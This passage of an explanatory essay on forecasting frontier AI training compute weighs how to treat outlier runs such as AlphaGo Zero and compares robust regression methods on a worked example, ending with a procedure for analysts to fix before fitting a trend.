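Epoch AI's projections differ much more between scenarios. By 2030, the conservative scenario has 61 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, the median one 235 and the aggressive one 528. The scenarios differ in spending, the number of notable models released each year and how many of those are close in size to the largest run. Using the spread of model sizes from 2017 instead of 2010 can change the count by up to a factor of 2. Epoch AI also tested its method on past data by extrapolating the compute trend directly. Its predictions of the number of new models in 2024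 were off by an average of 5 when projecting from two years earlier and 8.5 when projecting from five years earlier.

A threshold set relative to the largest run is much less sensitive to the growth rate, because it rises as the largest run grows. For each year from 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning project a median of 14 to 16 models within a factor of ten of the largest run. But an outlier can raise such a threshold sharply, as AlphaGo Zero did to the similar threshold in Lohn's selection rule.

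## Ways to treat an extreme run, and the case for each

Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero would have improved all three past forecasts compared above, but that doesn't mean forecasters should remove every run far above the trend line. The right treatment depends on why the run is so far above it. The developer may have built a different kind of system, the analyst may have counted its operations differently, the estimate may be wrong, or the developer may really have used far more compute than anyone else.

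### Why a run stands out

Inconsistent counting is the easiest cause of an extreme value to fix. AlphaGo Zero's total changes by a factor of nearly 500 depending on whether it includes self-play, so an analyst should choose one rule and recalculate every game system under it before fitting a trend. No regression method can replace this step. In Epoch AI's current table, AlphaStar's total probably includes the games it played and AlphaGo Zero's does not, yet neither figure looks wrong on a chart.

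If the compute estimate for an extreme run is wrong, it is best to correct it. AlphaStar appeared to use 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP until Lyzhov redid the estimate with inputs from DeepMind's *Nature* paper, which cut the figure by a factor of 12. AlphaGo Master has no such paper, so an analyst can only give the run less weight. Deleting it is harder to justify, because even a rough figure carries some information.

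The sample should exclude any kind of system that the forecast does not cover. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's AI Act applies only to general-purpose AI. A Go program would not count towards the Act's threshold however much compute it used, so a forecast of how many models the Act will cover can leave out AlphaGo Zero wherever it falls on the chart. For consistency, that forecast should also leave out AlphaStar and OpenAI Five.

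An extreme run that reflects a real jump in spending should normally stay in the dataset. Grok 3, for example, is a language model whose operations Epoch AI counted in the usual way, and the estimate is fairly good. It used so much compute because xAI built a very large cluster and trained on it for months. Removing it from a forecast of the largest language models would exclude the kind of run the forecast is meant to predict.

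AlphaGo Zero is a difficult case because several causes of an extreme value apply at once. It was a game-playing system, its compute total depends on the counting rule, and by one rough estimate it cost $35 million, far more than GPT-3 did three years later. Sevilla and colleagues asked whether AlphaGo was "a unique project given this milestone" and left the question open. In such cases it makes sense to settle first how to count the compute, then how good the estimate is, then whether the system belongs in the sample. If the run still stands out, high spending is the likely explanation.

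### Choosing which runs belong in the sample

Restricting the data to one domain excludes the Go systems without singling them out, but it can distort the trend in another way. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024, nearly twice the rate for frontier models. Much of that growth came from language models starting small and catching up with the rest of the field around 2020.

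The order of the steps can avoid this. To compare Chinese and other language models, using data from January 2025, Epoch AI first selected the ten largest models of any kind at each date in each group, and only then removed models that did not handle language and models from before 2018. This kept out language models that were still far below the frontier. Outside China, a single line with growth of 4.8x a year fitted the remaining models, with no slowdown around 2020.

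The same comparison excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as outliers, "following previous work". Neither is a language model and both date from 2017, so the later steps would have removed them anyway. Excluding them could matter only by freeing two places in the top ten for other models.

A domain can also be too narrow to give a precise growth rate. When Epoch AI looked only at OpenAI's flagship GPT models, it had five runs, and it estimated growth of 10.9x a year with a 90% interval from 4.0x to 62.6x.

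Dropping a named run is simpler, and sometimes there is a good reason to do it. Epoch AI left the model in the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training algorithm, out of OpenAI's own trend because the paper came out before OpenAI officially started and was meant to demonstrate the algorithm. Those reasons would apply however much compute the model used. Epoch AI dropped the Go systems because most of their compute went into simulating games. That reason also doesn't depend on size, but Epoch AI did not apply it to other game systems.

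Selecting runs that were among the N largest when they were released avoids such judgements. An extreme run takes up only one of the N places, so it has little effect on which other runs are selected, but it stays in the fit as a high point and can still pull the trend line.

A small N tracks the largest run more closely but leaves fewer data points. Epoch AI found that outside China, the largest models had grown 4.2x a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8x for the top ten. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 2. In China, the rates were 3.1x for the largest models and 2.9x for the top ten, so the largest run does not consistently grow more slowly than the top ten.

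### Weighting runs by their uncertainty

Ordinary least squares gives a guess the same weight as a published figure. Weighted least squares multiplies each run's squared distance from the line by a weight, usually one divided by the variance of the estimate, so runs with uncertain estimates have less effect on the line.

Epoch AI's confidence grades are a starting point for setting weights. A 90% interval extends about 1.645 standard deviations either way, so the margins of 3x for confident estimates, 10x for likely ones and 31x for speculative ones correspond to standard deviations of about 0.30, 0.61 and 0.91 orders of magnitude. Weights based on these standard deviations alone would be in the ratio 9 : 2.25 : 1.

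That ratio is too extreme, because runs would scatter around the trend even if everyone knew their compute exactly. The analyst should add the variance of this real scatter to the variance of each estimate. If the real scatter has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the ratio becomes roughly 3.2 : 1.7 : 1.

In the invented history of 13 half-yearly runs, 12 lie exactly on a line that grows 5x a year and the last is 22 times above it. That one run raises the ordinary fit to 6.1x a year. If its estimate is speculative and the others are confident, the milder weights lower the fit to 5.4x and the extreme ones to 5.2x.

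Epoch AI's grades are not ideal for weighting because each one describes the most uncertain of three recorded values: training compute, number of parameters and dataset size. If a developer reported its compute exactly but said little about its data, the run would still get a low grade. Weighting also usually assumes that errors are independent, but analysts scaled AlphaGo Master's figure from AlphaGo Zero's, so an error in AlphaGo Zero's figure would carry over to AlphaGo Master's.

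Uncertainty also varies across developers. Since GPT-4, several leading companies have disclosed little about their largest models, so a weighted fit would depend more on older and more open ones. Cottier and colleagues had a similar problem estimating training costs, because Google does not sell its TPU chips and the price of the hardware behind many of its models is therefore uncertain. When they excluded models trained on TPUs, the sample shrank from 41 to 22 and the estimated growth in cost rose from 2.4x to 3.0x a year.

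Leaving out models trained on TPUs gives them a weight of zero, which is hard to justify by uncertainty alone. Cottier and colleagues estimate that their cost figures are within a factor of about 5 of the true cost for models trained on TPUs, and 3 or 4 for those trained on GPUs. Weights based on these margins would give a TPU model about two-thirds as much weight as a GPU model. Estimated growth is faster without the TPU models, perhaps partly because excluding them removes Google's models.

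Weighting runs by how reliable their compute estimates are suits AlphaGo Master, whose compute is a guess. It reduces AlphaGo Zero's influence on the trend much less, because DeepMind published most of the inputs and the estimate that includes self-play is fairly reliable.

### Huber regression

Robust regression reduces the effect of distant points without requiring the analyst to decide which runs are outliers. Ordinary least squares uses the squared distance from the line as the penalty, so a run twice as far away counts four times as much. Peter Huber's method squares the distance only up to a threshold, beyond which the penalty grows linearly.

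The software starts with an ordinary fit. It then gives each run beyond the threshold a weight equal to the threshold divided by the run's distance from the line, refits the line, and repeats these steps until the line stops changing.

With a threshold of a factor of 2 above or below the line, Huber's method gives growth of 5.3x a year for the 13-run history. That estimate would stay the same if the last run were 2,200 times too high instead of 22 times, whereas the ordinary least squares estimate would rise to 8.3x. The extreme run still pulls the line upwards, but only up to a limit. But Huber's method doesn't limit the leverage that comes from a run's date, so a run at the end of the window can still tilt the line more than one in the middle.

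### Theil–Sen regression

The Theil–Sen method fits a trend line using medians instead of squared distances. The analyst calculates the slope of the line through each pair of runs and takes the median of those slopes. To set the line's height, the analyst subtracts median slope × date from each run's log compute and takes the median of the results.

Thirteen runs make 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs. In the invented history, 66 pairs leave out the extreme run, and each has the true slope of 0.699, or 5x a year. The 12 pairs that include it have slopes ranging from 0.92 (8.4x a year), when the other run is at year 0, to 3.38 (about 2,400x a year), when the other run is half a year earlier.

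The median of 78 slopes is the average of the 39th and 40th in order of size. The 66 true slopes come first, so both values are 0.699 and the fitted growth is exactly 5x, regardless of the size of the extreme run.

Theil–Sen can generally tolerate bad values in up to 29.3% of the data. If a fraction f of the runs is bad, about (1 − f)² of the pairs of runs contain only good runs. That share must exceed one half, so f must be below 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293.

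Problems arise when several recent runs are all high. In the next table, the last few of the 13 runs are each 22 times above the original line.

| High runs at the end | Pairs with the true slope | Least squares | Theil–Sen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 of 78 | 6.1x a year | 5.0x a year |
| 2 | 56 of 78 | 7.3x a year | 5.0x a year |
| 3 | 48 of 78 | 8.3x a year | 5.0x a year |
| 4 | 42 of 78 | 9.2x a year | 5.0x a year |
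| 5 | 38 of 78 | 9.9x a year | 8.6x a year |

Four high runs are slightly more than 29.3% of the data, but the method still gives 5x. This is because the four are equally high, so the slopes between them are also 0.699. With five high runs, slopes of 0.699 are no longer a majority, and the estimate jumps to 8.6x.

The result for four high runs could mislead a forecaster even more. The slope is right, but the height of the line still comes from the nine older runs. If developers have moved to a permanently higher level of spending, the forecast for the next run will be 22 times too low. A related method, repeated median regression, finds the median slope of the lines joining each run to the others, then takes the median of those medians. It tolerates almost half the data being bad and would still give 5x in this example with five high runs, so it would be even slower to reflect a real change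 of level.

Real compute data also lack a large group of runs that lie exactly on a line. Seven well-known large runs illustrate the effect: GNMT, AlphaGo Zero (at its older compute figure), GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Grok 3 and Grok 4. They are not a complete list of records. Least squares gives growth of 3.2x a year with AlphaGo Zero and 3.7x without it, while Theil–Sen gives 3.6x with it and 3.9x without.

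Theil–Sen thus roughly halves the effect of AlphaGo Zero but does not remove it. Six of the 21 pairs of runs include AlphaGo Zero. Its pair with GNMT has a very steep slope, but its five pairs with later runs have shallow ones. With only seven runs in the sample, these six slopes are enough to lower the median.

### Quantile regression

Least squares fits a line to the average run, but many forecasters want to know about the largest runs. Quantile regression can fit a line near the top of the data. For the 90th percentile, it penalizes a run above the line nine times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so about 10% of runs lie above the line. For the 50th percentile, it penalizes both sides equally, and the line follows the median.

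A median line through the 13 invented runs gives growth of exactly 5x a year. A 90th-percentile line is meant to follow the top of the data, which here is a single extreme run, so it goes straight from the first point to that run and gives 8.4x a year.

| Treatment of the 13 runs | Fitted growth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 6.1x a year |
| Extreme run left out | 5.0x a year |
| Extreme run weighted as speculative | 5.4x a year |
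| Huber, threshold of a factor of 2 | 5.3x a year |
| Theil–Sen | 5.0x a year |
| Quantile regression, 50th percentile | 5.0x a year |
| Quantile regression, 90th percentile | 8.4x a year |

The methods that come closest to 5x do so because this history was built with one bad point and no change in the trend. If the last run were the start of faster growth, their estimates would be too low.

More data would make a high-percentile line more stable, but there are few very large runs. Among the 96 frontier models in Epoch AI's 2024 sample without the Go systems, only about ten would lie above a 90th-percentile line. Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression*, describe this shortage of tail data as a general problem with extreme quantiles. They instead divide the data into blocks, take the maximum of each, and fit a distribution designed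 for maxima, whose parameters can change with other variables.

For compute, each block could be a year, and its maximum would be that year's largest run. This matches the forecaster's question well, but the years from 2010 to 2025 provide only 16 maxima. The distribution has three parameters, and more if any of them changes with time. Vidagbandji and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, not on a series this short.

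Kumar and Manning took a simpler approach and expressed the largest run as a share of the year's total training compute. In their data, GPT-3 used 46% of the 2020 total, and Google's language model Minerva used 15% of the 2022 total. For most of their forecasts, they drew the share from a range of 5% to 50%. A single run cannot exceed 100% of the total, which limits how far an extreme value can distort the share.

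Even so, they removed the AlphaGo systems as outliers and also excluded the 2018 share, 78%, which the image classifier ResNet-101 used. With the older figures, AlphaGo Zero would have accounted for about 63% of the 2017 total, less than ResNet-101's share, because AlphaGo Master would have accounted for almost all of the rest. For a given total, allowing shares of up to 78% would raise the highest possible forecast of the largest run by a factor of only about 1.6.

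### The case against leaving runs out

The largest run of 2028 will be an extreme, so it seems strange to remove past extremes from the data used to forecast it. Sevilla and colleagues warn that record runs reflect "expensive efforts to push the SotA" (the state of the art) more than the underlying trend. But this forecast needs to account for such efforts, because other developers may again give one project far more compute than usual.

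A forecaster can answer this by estimating growth and scatter separately. They can fit the trend line without AlphaGo Zero, then measure how far past record runs, including AlphaGo Zero, deviated from it. Extending the line to 2028 gives the central forecast, and adding those deviations gives the interval. AlphaGo Zero then has no effect on the central forecast, but the interval still allows for another project like it.

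It is harder to prevent analysts from choosing exclusions that give a preferred result. With only 13 runs, an analyst who may drop up to two has 92 samples to choose from. This bias need not be deliberate in studies of compute trends, because researchers can find a run odd when it spoils a trend they already expected. The 2022 study set its thresholds to match a judgement by eye, so its exclusions could have been biased in this way.

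Some analyses exclude the AlphaGo systems by citing earlier work instead of giving a reason. Kumar and Manning cited the 2022 study, but that study kept both systems in its main regression and removed them only in an appendix. Epoch AI's comparison with China also relies on earlier work. By 2025 the exclusion had become a convention, even in analyses where it could make little difference.

Even an analyst who keeps every run still has to choose a curve. In its comparison with China, Epoch AI's stated rule was to choose the curve with the lowest BIC. If the BIC values differed by less than 2, it compared errors on held-out data, and if those errors differed by less than 5%, it took the curve with the fewest parameters. It also rejected curves that jumped downwards, which it considered implausible for the frontier.

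If Epoch AI had used the lowest BIC as its only rule, it would have estimated recent growth in China at 3.5x a year instead of 2.9x, and the time for Chinese models to catch up with others at 1.5 years instead of 2.

These rules would also matter for Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of frontier models. With the Go systems included, the discontinuous fit had the lowest BIC and gave recent growth of 4.35x a year. But its line almost certainly drops after the Go systems, and the later rules ban downward jumps, so they would exclude this fit and select the kinked one, which gives 3.3x. Without the Go systems, the rules would also select the kinked fit, with growth of 4.2x. The ban is not neutral, because a drop is expected after a few isolated giant runs. Rules like these can prevent an analyst from choosing a result only if they are written before the trend is fitted.

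An unusual run may also be an early example of a method that later becomes central, as AlphaGo Zero was with reinforcement learning. In May 2024 Epoch AI set the Go systems aside partly because they had learned through intensive reinforcement learning. Just over a year later, that method may have accounted for a third of Grok 4's compute.

That is a good reason to count self-play in AlphaGo Zero's total, but a weaker reason to include the total in a trend. Developers later returned to AlphaGo Zero's method, but the compute DeepMind used for it did not predict how much they would use. Reinforcement learning for language models started at around 1% of pre-training compute and then grew. A forecaster who had extended the trend from AlphaGo Zero in 2017 would have overestimated GPT-3's training compute by a factor of more than 200.

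A forecaster can check whether another developer trains a system of similar size. After AlphaGo Zero, none did until GPT-3, more than two and a half years later, or until Google's Meena a few months before that, by Lyzhov's estimate. After Grok 3, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 within ten days, at about 60% of Grok 3's compute. Two such runs so close together are much better evidence of a new level of spending, though they come from only two companies. Confirmation takes time, so this method cannot help with a forecast made right after an extreme run.

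What someone wants to forecast should settle most of these disputes. Calling a run an outlier doesn't by itself justify any particular treatment. A forecast of demand for AI chips should count every large run, including all self-play, because game systems need chips as much as language models do. A forecast of the largest language model can leave out Go programs but should keep Grok 3. A robust trend line is a sensible choice for forecasting the typical frontier model, but a forecast of the largest run should also account for deviations from that line.

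If the purpose of the forecast doesn't determine how to treat the run, the forecaster can publish results with and without it. Readers can then see how much the results depend on a choice that the data can't determine. This requires repeating the whole analysis, because removing a run can bring others into the sample, move a break date or change the starting point. The comparison should include the final forecast as well as the growth rate. Kumar and Manning made such a comparison for another subjective choice, the weight they gave to historical growth. Raising that weight from 10% to 50% increased their median forecast of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 from 150 to 195.

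### A procedure to write down before fitting

A forecaster could fix the following steps in advance:

1. State the quantity and the date of the forecast, for example the largest training run for a publicly released language model by the end of 2028.
2. Choose one rule for counting operations, including self-play and generated training data, and apply it to every run.
3. Name the dataset and the date of the copy, the start of the window, and the rule for selecting runs, such as the ten largest at release.
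4. Write any exclusion as a rule about the kind of system, with no reference to its compute, and apply it to all systems of that kind.
5. Choose the fitting method, the curves to compare and the test that will decide between them. State whether the line may jump downwards.
6. Choose the starting point for the forecast and the past deviations that will determine its interval. An extreme run left out of the fit can still count among these deviations.
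7. If a record run lies more than 3 times above the line fitted without it, check how its operations were counted and how good the estimate is. Then repeat steps 3 to 6 with and without the run, and publish both forecasts.
8. Set a condition for treating such a run as a new level, for example that a second developer comes within a factor of 3 of it within a year.

The factor of 3 in step 7 matches the margin Epoch AI allows for a confident estimate. The thresholds in step 8 are more arbitrary, and another forecaster could reasonably choose a factor of 2 or a period of 18 months, as long as they choose before the result is known.
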